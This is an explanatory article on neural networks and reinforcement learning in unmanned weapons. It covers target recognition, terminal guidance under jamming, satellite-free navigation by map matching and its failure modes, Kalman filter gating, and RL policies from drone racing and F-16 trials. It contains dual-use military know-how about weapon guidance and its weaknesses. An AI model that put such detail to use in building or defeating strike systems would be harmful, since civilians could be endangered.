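# Deep learning and reinforcement learning for autonomous military navigation and strike

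## What is learned in an unmanned weapon, and what people still decide

An unmanned weapon is an armed aircraft, missile, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. Until recently, either engineers wrote out its route and steering rules in full, or a pilot controlled it by radio. Makers are now replacing parts of both methods with neural networks, software that learns its behaviour from examples or practice instead of following written rules. The war between Russia and Ukraine has driven much of this work since 2022. Most of the learned software in these weapons uses deep learning, which trains a many-layered network on examples to map inputs such as images to outputs such as labels. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more of a numerical reward becomes more likely. Publicly known uses of RL have so far been mainly in simulators and test aircraft.

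An "AI drone" mission breaks into separate functions, and a maker may train a neural network for one of them and leave the rest to ordinary code. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from a Washington research institute, describes Ukrainian firms that sell a single function, such as recognition, as a module that fits many kinds of craft.

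| Function | Usual conventional part | Usual learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing position | Satellite receiver, motion sensors, and arithmetic that blends their readings | In some aircraft, matching of camera images to a stored map |
| Controlling flight | Autopilot that corrects tilt, height and speed by fixed formulas | Rarely any outside research and trials |
| Recognising a target | Comparison with stored templates, in older systems | A trained vision model |
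| Final approach | A steering formula | Software that keeps hold of the target from one image to the next |
| Breaking off | Time limits, area boundaries, the operator's abort command | Little or nothing |

A single weapon can combine items from any of the columns. In a Ukrainian company's demonstration for CSIS, one algorithm followed a moving truck, a second managed the flight, and a separate neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) lists satellite-free navigation, image recognition, target locking and terminal guidance (automatic steering at the end of an approach) as examples of specific tasks for a trained model, though it adds that some may need more advanced software. Narrow, predictable tasks suit the small computers that fit on a cheap drone.

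Learning plays the smallest part in breaking off an attack. Calling off a strike because a bus has pulled up beside the target tank, for example, requires a judgement about the whole scene. If that judgement is made at all, it is usually made by a person, who sends the decision to the weapon by radio.

### How a network comes to do its task

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces scores, such as 0.9 for "truck". With random weights the scores are meaningless, and training finds weights that make them useful.

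In supervised learning, people first label the examples, marking one patch of a picture as a truck and another as a tree. A program compares the network's output with the label, computes the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like, so nobody can check the finished rule line by line as they could a steering formula. Engineers learn what the network does by testing it on examples that were not used in training.

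The training examples therefore matter as much as the network. A volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's defence ministry began in 2022 with footage from fixed cameras along main roads. After Russian forces left the north, the footage started to come from drones, which showed smaller objects from new angles. The models trained on the road cameras became much less useful, according to CSIS. Engineers call this difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. The team responded by adopting common labelling standards and a separate set of test images, which included tanks in other colours, under camouflage and hidden in bushes. Combat footage is the scarcest training material. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) describes an air-defence drone whose makers trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of real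 interceptions, though an operator still confirms each target.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns from rewards instead of labels. It tries an action, receives a reward or penalty (points for staying level, a penalty for hitting the ground), and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The result is a learned policy, a function that takes in what the system senses and outputs its next action. Most of the practice happens in simulation because early attempts crash.

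In both methods, the weights normally stay fixed once the software is installed on the weapon. Engineers retrain the model on the ground with new data and load the updated version. A weapon that "learns from the battlefield" therefore usually does so between flights, and people choose what it is trained on.

### Learned perception is common, learned control is not

A detector is a trained vision model that marks objects in an image and assigns each a class and a confidence score. Another component has to turn its output into a bank or a dive, and that component can be entirely conventional. One Ukrainian firm, for example, pairs its trained recognition software with an ordinary autopilot. A learned policy would take over the steering as well, or handle both detection and steering at once.

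It is hard to establish whether any fielded strike weapon uses an RL-trained policy to fly or pick targets. The public accounts cited here contain no examples, though some may exist. CSIS reports that some Ukrainian recognition systems use RL but does not identify one, and it adds that deployed systems were still limited to basic recognition and tracking. Ukrainian officials refused to discuss the technology in their long-range drones.

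The clearest public example of RL in the air comes from a crewed fighter. Helsing (2025), a European defence company, announced that its agent Centaur had flown Saab's Gripen E against another Gripen over the Baltic Sea and had told the pilot when to fire. The company says it trained the agent through self-play, a form of RL in which a program practises against versions of itself.

The name of a programme or product is poor evidence of whether it uses reinforcement learning. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, reported in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 under a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, but that name doesn't show how the agent was trained. UNITED24 Media's *Shield AI and Destinus Deploy Autonomous Flight System in Interceptor Drones* mentions an upgraded version of a cruise missile that Ukraine already uses, with "combat AI" from the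 American firm Shield AI. That software might include a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The part of it that CSIS saw described, on a reconnaissance drone in Ukraine, combines camera, satellite and motion-sensor readings to estimate position and speed, which doesn't require reinforcement learning.

### Why jamming creates the demand

Remote control depends on a continuous radio link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, calls that link a tether and treats it as the critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. A jammer floods a band of frequencies with noise so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Jamming the control and video link cuts off the pilot's view and stops commands from reaching the aircraft. Jamming satellite navigation leaves the aircraft without a position fix, even if the pilot can still see through the camera. Visual navigation,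 which estimates position from camera images, compensates for the loss of satellite navigation, and terminal guidance compensates for the loss of the pilot's control.

Even without jamming, hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block the radio link. Friendly jammers also interfere with it, according to the commander of Ukraine's drone forces. A working link may still lag by two to three seconds, according to the earlier CSIS paper, and in that time a lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. These problems matter little for the approach once terminal guidance has locked on from outside the jammed zone, and the technique has greatly raised hit rates, according to the same paper. A single small strike drone can also occupy three to six people, by the count in *Defining Autonomy*.

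However, the abort command travels over the same link that jamming disrupts. Forces buy software that lets a weapon continue through jamming, but that is also when a supervisor is least able to call it back.

### Who chooses the target

Under remote control, a person finds the target on a video feed and steers the weapon until impact. With terminal guidance, a person still finds and confirms the target, then hands the steering over to the weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US directive on autonomy in weapons uses the same test. Writers often describe a human as "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person's consent to attack, and "on the loop" if a person watches and can stop it.

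Most of the learned software used in combat handles terminal guidance and related tasks. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls it "task-level autonomy". Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes a typical case in a September 2026 Salon article. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link but still struck a probable Russian tank that an operator had already selected.

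McAuliffe finds no reliable count of drones with such functions but judges that they make up a small share of the millions in use. In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of that year's production. The share may be rising fast. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source for more than 10,000 launches of this one type in three months. The Hornet has AI-enabled optical tracking, but the launch count does not show how often the software chose the target.

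The evidence that weapons select their own targets in combat is weaker, and experts are not consistent about it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements are mainly about the V2U, a Russian drone known from Ukrainian analysis of wreckage. Salon reports that the wrecks held a computer suited to AI software and that later examples had no external communications equipment. The missing communications equipment is good evidence that no operator could intervene after launch, but weaker evidence of what the software chose, since a drone with a preloaded target area might leave similar remains.

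TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish demonstration on a test range in January 2026, in which a small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People set the limits of the mission and started it, and a pilot stood by with a working link throughout.

A weapon can select its own targets without learning. Israel's Harpy has searched for and attacked radar transmitters since the 1990s, using the signals they emit to find them. Learned vision lets a weapon also select targets that emit no signal, such as trucks, but it introduces its own recognition errors.

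The hardware also doesn't determine how much control people keep. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Its maker nevertheless said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The US Air Force has kept the same rule for its new unmanned fighter escorts. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that when one fired an inert missile at a simulated target in July, a human operator retained the decision to release weapons.

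A person's choice of target can also be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets.

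### How errors multiply, and what counts as success

Suppose that tests of the separate stages give these results: the aircraft reaches the right area 95 percent of the time, its software recognises the target 90 percent of the time, and the final approach succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the stages fail independently, the chance that all three succeed is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77.

Of 100 launches, 95 arrive, about 86 find the target, and 77 hit it. Nearly a quarter of the missions fail even though each stage has a high success rate. Raising recognition to 99 percent would increase the number of hits only to 85.

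The 77 percent success rate assumes that failures at different stages are independent, but fog, for example, can disrupt both navigation and recognition on the same flight. The overall success rate would be 90 percent if these failures overlapped as much as possible, because missions lost at one stage would have failed at another anyway, and 75 percent if they never overlapped. The assumption matters far more across a fleet. An average of 77 percent could describe a force that loses about 23 aircraft in every raid of 100, or one that loses a whole raid almost one time in four because every aircraft carries the same faulty map. The second pattern is called correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a model, a map or a flaw.

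The 77 percent also counts only completed missions. The law of war has other requirements, including that attackers distinguish military targets from civilians and that expected civilian harm not be excessive relative to the military gain. A mission may count as a success even if the drone's detector mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the drone then flies a perfect approach, while a drone that falls in an empty field counts as a failure even though it may harm nobody. In July 2026, according to Salon, Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target area and onboard software picked the exact aim point; the strike killed three civilians. The guidance worked, but a hit rate doesn't show whether the strike was lawful or whether anyone meant to hit the people who died.

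People who agree on these facts still disagree about how far a force may rely on a learned component once no human can correct it. Some argue that learned guidance should be compared with a pilot on a jammed link, and that it already does better. Others would accept it only within limits that engineers can set and test separately. A third group would let it steer towards a target but not yet choose one.

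## Finding the way without satellite signals or a pilot

A drone that has lost its satellite signals and contact with its pilot must still reach the right area before its recognition or steering software is useful. It can track its movement since its last known position or match the ground below to a stored map. Most systems in published research do both.

### Why the error grows with distance

An inertial sensor unit contains accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. Errors in the readings accumulate in these sums. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the position error after t seconds is ½bt². If b is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

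A camera slows the growth of error in inertial navigation. In visual odometry, software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a roof, finds them again in the next, and works out from their shift how the camera moved. A single camera can't distinguish a small movement near the ground from a large one high above it, so the inertial sensors or an altimeter must supply the scale. *Long Distance GNSS-Denied Visual Inertial Navigation* (2023), a study of fixed-wing aircraft, found that adding a camera cut the horizontal error to a small fraction of the purely inertial one. The error still grew without limit, because each new estimate builds on the previous one, including its errors.

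Engineers often express this drift as a percentage of the distance flown. A drift of 1 percent is 200 metres after 20 kilometres. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone, described to CSIS a target more than 1,250 kilometres away, where the same 1 percent would be more than 12.5 kilometres. A one-degree heading error also puts the aircraft about 350 metres to the side after 20 kilometres.

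Drift can exceed 1 percent in practice. In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) describe their winning entry in a German contest for drones flying below 25 metres without satellite signals. On seven flights of 0.8 to 1.4 kilometres, their odometry had a typical error of 8 to 53 metres, or roughly 0.6 to 4 percent of the distance. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously.

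Height makes visual odometry harder. From high up, nearby and distant ground shift by almost the same amount between images, which gives the software little difference to measure, according to *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026). A drone that crosses its own path can sometimes recognise the place and correct its estimate of the whole route, but a strike drone on a one-way flight cannot. The American drone maker Skydio told CSIS that it had raised the maximum altitude of its satellite-free navigation from 30 to 300 metres.

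### Matching the view to a stored map

Map matching estimates an aircraft's position by comparing its camera's view with stored images whose coordinates are known. *A 2D Georeferenced Map Aided Visual-Inertial System for Precise UAV Localization* (2021) explains that the error doesn't accumulate, because the method does not add up past movements. A position fix after 500 kilometres can therefore be as accurate as one after five, and odometry only has to track the aircraft's position between fixes.

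In *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization*, Ye, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested a common version of the method at China's National University of Defense Technology. Before the flight, a neural network turns each tile of the map into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. In flight, the network does the same to the camera image, and the tiles with the most similar numbers give a rough position. Other software then matches points in the image with points in those tiles. A geometric calculation uses the matched points and stored ground heights to work out the camera's position.

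Cruise missiles navigated by matching maps long before neural networks were trained to do it. In terrain matching, a radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground along the missile's path, and a computer looks for the same profile in a stored elevation map. In scene matching, the computer compares the pattern of light and dark in a downward-looking picture with the pattern in a stored one. Engineers wrote both comparison rules by hand, and planners chose places with distinctive ground in advance. The approach works well if planners can predict the view closely, but snow, shadow or an unexpected angle changes the pattern.

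Training can teach a network to ignore seasonal changes. *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs* (2021) did this using only satellite images taken at different times of year. Such training generally adjusts the network's weights until it produces similar numbers for two pictures of the same place and different numbers for pictures of different places. The network can't match pictures by leaf cover, which changes between them, but it can use the layout of roads. *LSVL* (2022) extended matching across seasons to much larger areas.

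Learning helps far more at the first step, finding the right tile, than at the second, pairing points. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the best network ranked the right tile first in 62.4 percent of attempts, against 0.3 percent for a hand-designed comparison of brightness patterns. Many of the pictures were taken at a slant, which put the older method at a disadvantage. At the second step, the best network put 73.9 percent of positions within 5 metres, against 52.5 percent for SIFT, a hand-designed technique that predates deep learning. Several other learned methods did worse than SIFT.

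The drone that won the German contest used a method closer to that of cruise missiles. It measured the heights of trees and buildings with a laser scanner and compared them with a public elevation map using a fixed formula. The typical error with this method was 5 to 13 metres, although odometry alone was slightly more accurate on two flights. Other teams tried matching camera images to satellite photographs. Werner and colleagues call this highly unreliable at such low heights, where the camera sees walls and foliage that look very different from above.

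### What the published tests found

The quality of the map can matter more than the quality of the network. Ye and colleagues took 18,000 pictures over 15 Chinese cities and their surroundings, by day and night, and tested the best combination of methods with two maps: a detailed one made from earlier drone flights over the same ground, and an ordinary satellite map with coarse height data. With the detailed map, 74.1 percent of position estimates were accurate to within 5 metres, compared with 18.5 percent with the satellite map. Since a force can rarely send a mapping drone over enemy territory beforehand, the lower figure is probably the better guide for a long-range strike.

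Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, match buildings by geometry rather than appearance. A trained network marks the buildings in each picture, and hand-designed software compares their shapes and spacing with a public database of building outlines. When the search area reached 254 square kilometres, this method located all seven test flights, while competing methods failed every time. Because it relies on buildings, it would have little to match over steppe.

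*NGPS* (2026) combined satellite matching with visual odometry and cut the error to less than a third of that from odometry alone. In *UASTHN*, Xiao and Loianno (2025) matched thermal images from night flights to satellite maps. In *SatFix*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of finding a position from one slanted view, but they used images rendered from Google Earth rather than taken in flight. Using nine views reduced the median error from 46 to 22 metres.

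| Test | Terrain and height | Position error | Failed or poor matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, satellite map | Cities, farmland and mountains, 30–300 m | 18.5% within 5 m | 41.5% wrong by more than 20 m |
| Ye and colleagues, drone-made map | Same | 74.1% within 5 m | 5.8% wrong by more than 20 m |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | Suburbs, housing and commercial districts, 97–116 m | 4–41 m | None of 7 flights when searching 254 km²; 2 of 7 at 452 km² |
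| *NGPS* | Five sequences, including farmland, 60–150 m | 2.9 m, with odometry | 13% of matches |
| Xiao and Loianno | Desert, farms and roads at night | 7 m on average | 2.5% rejected as doubtful |
| Zeng and colleagues, one view | Rendered views around buildings | 46 m median | 48% wrong by more than 50 m |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each team defines failure differently. The 97 percent "success rate" in Xiao and Loianno's summary is the share of matches their software accepted, and some of those could still be wrong. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) excludes the worst stretches of flight, where the error exceeds 50 metres, from its average error.

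The tests also differ in how much information the software starts with. Zeng and colleagues give it a map 630 metres on a side that contains the drone's location. An aircraft that had drifted 12.5 kilometres without a fix would need a search area larger than any in the table. Many methods also need a rough heading. When Ye and colleagues added heading errors with a typical size of 30 degrees, the share of position estimates within 5 metres of the true location fell by about 4 percentage points, but at 60 degrees it fell by 26. The compass on the contest-winning drone was off by up to 30 degrees in places.

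### What is known of its use in Ukraine

Long-range Ukrainian drones must cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. An unnamed industry representative told CSIS that some of these drones navigate by comparing sensor readings with satellite and terrain data loaded before launch, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. The Lyutyi could fly parts of its route this way, but people mostly steered its final approach.

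Ukraine's defence ministry says its "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front, navigate by matching roads, rivers and the shape of the land to stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*). It says operators fly the drones at first and onboard software takes over navigation near the target. The ministry does not report the navigation error in metres or how often matching fails. The manufacturer ZIR System offered CSIS a single test as validation of its own optical navigation, a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point without GPS but was much shorter than the ranges the ministry describes.

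The Russian V2U drones that reportedly carried no communications equipment must have held their course without a pilot. Their computers could have been used for navigation, target recognition or both, and a wreck doesn't show how accurate they were. There is good reason to think both sides use visual navigation, but very little evidence of how well it works.

### How a match fails

Matching software can locate a picture by sliding it across the map and measuring the mismatch at each position. A good match produces one position where the mismatch is much lower than elsewhere. Over a ploughed field or open water, the mismatch is nearly the same everywhere, which makes this failure fairly easy to notice. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026), which deals with aircraft taxiing at airports, also describes a partial failure.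 A painted line fits equally well anywhere along its length, so the software can determine how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line but not how far along it. A long straight road would have a similar effect from the air.

Snow hides field boundaries and minor roads, so a winter view has less in common with a summer map. Fog and darkness make the remaining features harder to see. *WeatherPrompt* (2025), a method designed for bad weather, ranked the right satellite image first in 61 percent of attempts on pictures taken from 150 to 300 metres up, averaged over many kinds of weather, compared with 52 percent for the previous best method. Most evaluations assume clean images, as *ReLATE* (2026) points out, so published accuracy figures tend to reflect performance in fair weather.

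At night an ordinary camera may have too little light to produce a usable picture. Thermal cameras are usually used instead, and *ScalLoc* (2026) has assembled 216 day and night trajectories to train and test systems that use them. But thermal images of open ground at night can be almost blank, which causes the same problem as the ploughed field. A thick layer of cloud beneath the aircraft blocks the view of both kinds of camera. This stops both visual odometry and map matching, so the position error grows at the inertial rate again.

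Outdated maps are more confusing because some points match and others do not. Xiao and Loianno list new development as a cause of failed matches, and in a war zone the change may be a destroyed village or a collapsed bridge. They also found failures where the picture extended past the edge of the stored map.

In all these cases the software may detect that the match is poor, but it is much less likely to detect an error when the wrong place matches well. In fog, snow and over-exposed pictures, the older methods tested in *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* (2026) often returned plausible satellite images of the wrong place. In an example from Ye and colleagues, choosing one wrong tile put the drone's estimated position 649 metres from its true position.

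### Why a wrong match is worse than none

A drone that gets no match continues on odometry, and its computer can estimate how uncertain the position has become. If it accepts a wrong match, its estimated position jumps to the wrong place and the recorded uncertainty shrinks. The next search then starts around that place and may not cover the correct tile. Aviation engineers call this kind of output hazardously misleading information and require it to be rarer than a specified limit.

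The standard defence is a filter, a program that combines several sensors according to how much error it expects from each. A Kalman filter, the best-known type, moves its position estimate towards a new map fix by the fraction

K = σ² / (σ² + m²),

where σ is the expected error of the odometry and m that of the map fix. Suppose that the drone has flown 5 kilometres since its last fix, so that σ is 50 metres at 1 percent drift, and that m is 10 metres. Then K is 0.96, and the filter accepts nearly all of the correction. That is the right response to a good fix and a bad response to a wrong one, so engineers add a test before the update. If the fix and the odometry disagree by much more than their combined expected error, here about 51 metres, the filter discards the fix.

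With a limit of three times the expected error, about 153 metres, the filter would easily reject the 649-metre mistake but accept a look-alike street 100 metres away. The limit widens with every kilometre flown without a fix. After 25 kilometres, σ is 250 metres and the limit is about 750 metres, so the filter would accept the 649-metre mistake. The protection is therefore weakest after a long stretch without a fix, when the drone most needs one.

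*NLOS-Aware TDOA-Based UAV Localization* (2026) measured the effect of such a test on positions calculated from radio signals instead of images. Discarding fixes that would have required the drone to move at an impossible speed cut the 90th-percentile error from 850 to 109 metres, but left only 57 percent of the fixes. The study tuned the test's limits on the same data it used to report these results, though changing the limits had little effect.

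Other designs wait before settling on one position. Werner and colleagues used a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once and drops those that stop matching the map. In one test, they deliberately started the drone's position estimate 32 metres from the truth, and by the end of the flight the error was about 4 metres. They concluded that on a long flight, recovering from a bad estimate matters more than always having a small error. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) reports a similar finding from an indoor robot test. Software that matched each picture afresh kept jumping to a similar-looking part of the building, while software that took its earlier positions into account did not.

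Software can also check a match before passing it to the filter. Xiao and Loianno cut several smaller pictures out of each heat image, match them separately and reject the result if the locations differ. In their widest search, this lowered the average error from 12 to 7 metres. The check detects ambiguous matches, but it misses an error if all the smaller pictures match the same wrong place. *SASGeo* (2026) proposes tracking which map features contradict a match as well as which support it. Its trials so far use synthetic data, and harder tests of how well it rejects matches have yet to be done.

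A filter also depends on its sensors failing independently. Visual odometry and map matching often use the same camera, so fog can degrade both at once. Vehicles in a fleet that share an outdated map could also fail together.

### Position does not prevent collisions

An aircraft that knows its position to the metre can still hit an obstacle, because satellite maps don't show hanging cables or recent construction. Matching against the map every few seconds is also too slow for steering around a tree. Obstacle avoidance needs sensors that measure the distance to nearby objects and software that immediately replans the path.

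The contest-winning drone handled obstacle avoidance separately from positioning. Its laser scanner mapped a square centred on the drone, at most 60 metres on a side, ten times a second, and a conventional search program found a clear path through it. The map-matching software supplied only the direction to the next waypoint. The small size of the local map, rather than positioning accuracy, limited the drone's speed and therefore its range on one battery. Long-range strike drones can fly above most obstacles until the end of the route. The Lyutyi operator told CSIS that pipes and other structures around a target complicate the approach.

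## Training a policy to fly by reinforcement learning

The drone that won the German contest found and followed its path with conventional programs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) can replace such programs by turning an estimate of the drone's position and motion directly into control commands. The best public evidence on how well this works comes from civilian drone racing, because researchers publish their methods and independent organisers time the races. There is less public evidence from fighter aircraft because governments and companies withhold much of it.

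### States, actions and rewards

RL treats a flight as a series of decisions. At each step, the policy receives the state s, which for a racing drone includes its position, speed and tilt and the location of the next gate. The policy outputs an action a, such as a command to each of the four motors. A simulator then calculates where the drone goes next and returns a single number, the reward r. In racing, the reward is often the distance gained towards the next gate, with a deduction for a crash.

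The aim is to collect the most reward over the whole flight, even if that means giving some up at the next step. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, a study of civilian drones that gather readings from ground sensors, write this objective in its usual form:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here π is the policy, E is the average over many flights, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the policy makes 100 decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for 37 percent of its full value when γ is 0.99 and 90 percent when γ is 0.999. The lower setting could train a policy that flies through one gate at full speed and then can't turn in time for the next.

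### How practice changes the policy

A policy-gradient method starts with a policy that flies badly and adjusts its weights after each batch of practice flights. During practice the policy chooses its actions partly at random, so it tries different actions in similar situations. Suppose that a drone approaching a gate turns tightly half the time and widely the other half. After a tight turn it goes on to collect 12 points on average, and after a wide turn 8, so the average from this situation is 10. The advantage of the tight turn, meaning its difference from the average, is +2, and that of the wide turn is −2. The method then moves the weights in the direction

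E[A × ∇ log π(a|s)],

where A is the advantage and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Tight turns become more common and wide turns rarer. Nobody has told the program that tight turns are good. If they start to cause crashes as the drone gets faster, their advantage turns negative and the same rule makes them rarer again.

A batch contains a limited number of flights, so a large change to the weights might be a response to luck. A widely used method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the size of each change. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, give its formula. The program maximises the average of

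min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising the tight turn from 50 percent to more than 60 percent before it has flown a new batch. Progress in small steps takes a lot of practice. Lamenza and colleagues note that a policy may need millions of interactions with its environment, which is practical only in simulation.

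### How a reward sets the appetite for risk

Suppose that a racing policy can take one of two lines through a pair of gates. The fast line earns 10 points but ends in a crash one time in ten. The safe line always earns 8.5. If a crash earns nothing and costs a penalty c, the average value of the fast line is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × c = 9 − 0.1c.

The fast line is worth more than the safe line's 8.5 as long as the crash penalty c is less than 5. With a penalty of 2, the fast line is worth 8.8 and training favours it. With a penalty of 10, it is worth 8 and training favours the safe line. Whoever sets the penalty in effect decides how often the drone may crash, perhaps without realising it.

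The result also depends on how accurate the simulated crash rate is. If the fast line actually ends in a crash one time in five, its value is 8 − 0.2c, which is below 8.5 even when the crash penalty c is zero. A policy trained with a penalty of 2 in the simulator with the lower crash rate would still take the fast line and earn 7.6 on average in real flight.

### Racing against champion pilots

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to win races against champion pilots using only its own sensors. Human pilots in drone racing wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. The course had seven gates inside a space 30 metres square, and a race lasted three laps. A trained network found the gates' corners in the camera image, and other software compared them with a map of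 the course to estimate Swift's position. The learned policy then set the total thrust and rotation rates, the same commands that a human pilot gives. Training rewarded the policy for making progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, which improved the position estimate.

Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from flying slower. Swift had some physical advantages, including a reaction time of 40 milliseconds against an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had inertial sensors, while the pilots had only video. However, the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images a second.

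The pilots could slow down to avoid a crash when they had a clear lead. Swift had no information about its opponent and always aimed for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it may have taken too much risk when ahead and too little when behind.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) reports a stronger result with fewer sensors. The drone, built around software from Delft University of Technology, competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 with one forward-looking camera, in a hall with no motion-tracking system. A small policy, with three layers of 64 neurons, sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone's best time over two laps of an 11-gate course was 16.56 seconds, with a top speed of about 100 km/h. The fastest human time in the knockout races was 19.14 seconds. The drone beat three world champions in a row, although neither it nor its opponent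 recorded a finishing time in the final.

*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant at the same event, which used separate planning and control modules and reached 43 km/h in the main time trial. The two drones also differed in other ways, so the gap in speed doesn't measure the benefit of learning. Kaufmann and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which conventional planning methods matched or beat their policy in idealised simulation, but none came close to its lap times on the real course, even with highly accurate position data from motion-tracking cameras.

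The result was reversed in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing by five races to four in the Abu Dhabi final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), published by the losing team's institute, reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew controlled lines and waited for it to crash. The drone clipped a gate in the deciding race. It had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at about 12.03 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). Dajani does not specify whether the team trained its controller by RL, so the defeat is evidence about autonomous racing in general. One tournament win each also doesn't settle whether humans or autonomous drones are better. In both Swift's races and this final, however, the autonomous drone was fast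 enough to win but lost mostly because it crashed.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Dajani that Kim had also fallen during the contest but, unlike the team's drone, could recover. Swift had the same weakness as the team's drone, because Kaufmann and colleagues hadn't trained it to keep flying after a crash.

Autonomous racing drones also have trouble flying near other aircraft. In the multi-drone race of 2025, the Delft drone flew into a slower competitor because it could not detect other drones. In a four-drone race in 2026, two drones clipped gates almost immediately and a third spun off course. The Delft laboratory won one of that year's multi-drone races, according to Fast Company Middle East, so performance in traffic may be improving.

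Race organisers also remove some difficulties on purpose. Al Shehhi said that unfamiliar lighting can disrupt the camera, and Swift's vision software relied on the course looking as it had in training. The organisers of the AI Grand Prix, who plan a final in Ohio in November 2026, promise consistent indoor lighting for fairness. The gates on these courses stay in mapped positions, and nobody tries to interfere with the drone's sensors.

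### AI pilots in fighter aircraft

DARPA tested similar methods in simulated air combat in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams entered software that flew F-16s in close-range gun fights. Heron Systems, a small American company, had trained its agent by RL. The agent won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset, by five fights to none.

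The limits of the contest favoured the agents. They received the opponent's exact position and movement, which a real aircraft would have to estimate with its sensors. The Heron agent also made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which pilots may not practise in training because of the risk of collision. The 5–0 score therefore measures skill at aiming and manoeuvring in that simulator. It does not measure the ability to find an opponent, identify it or decide whether to attack.

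DARPA and the US Air Force next put machine-learning agents in the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The first flights were in California in December 2022. By September 2023 the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month an agent flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, first from defensive positions and later nose to nose, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other.

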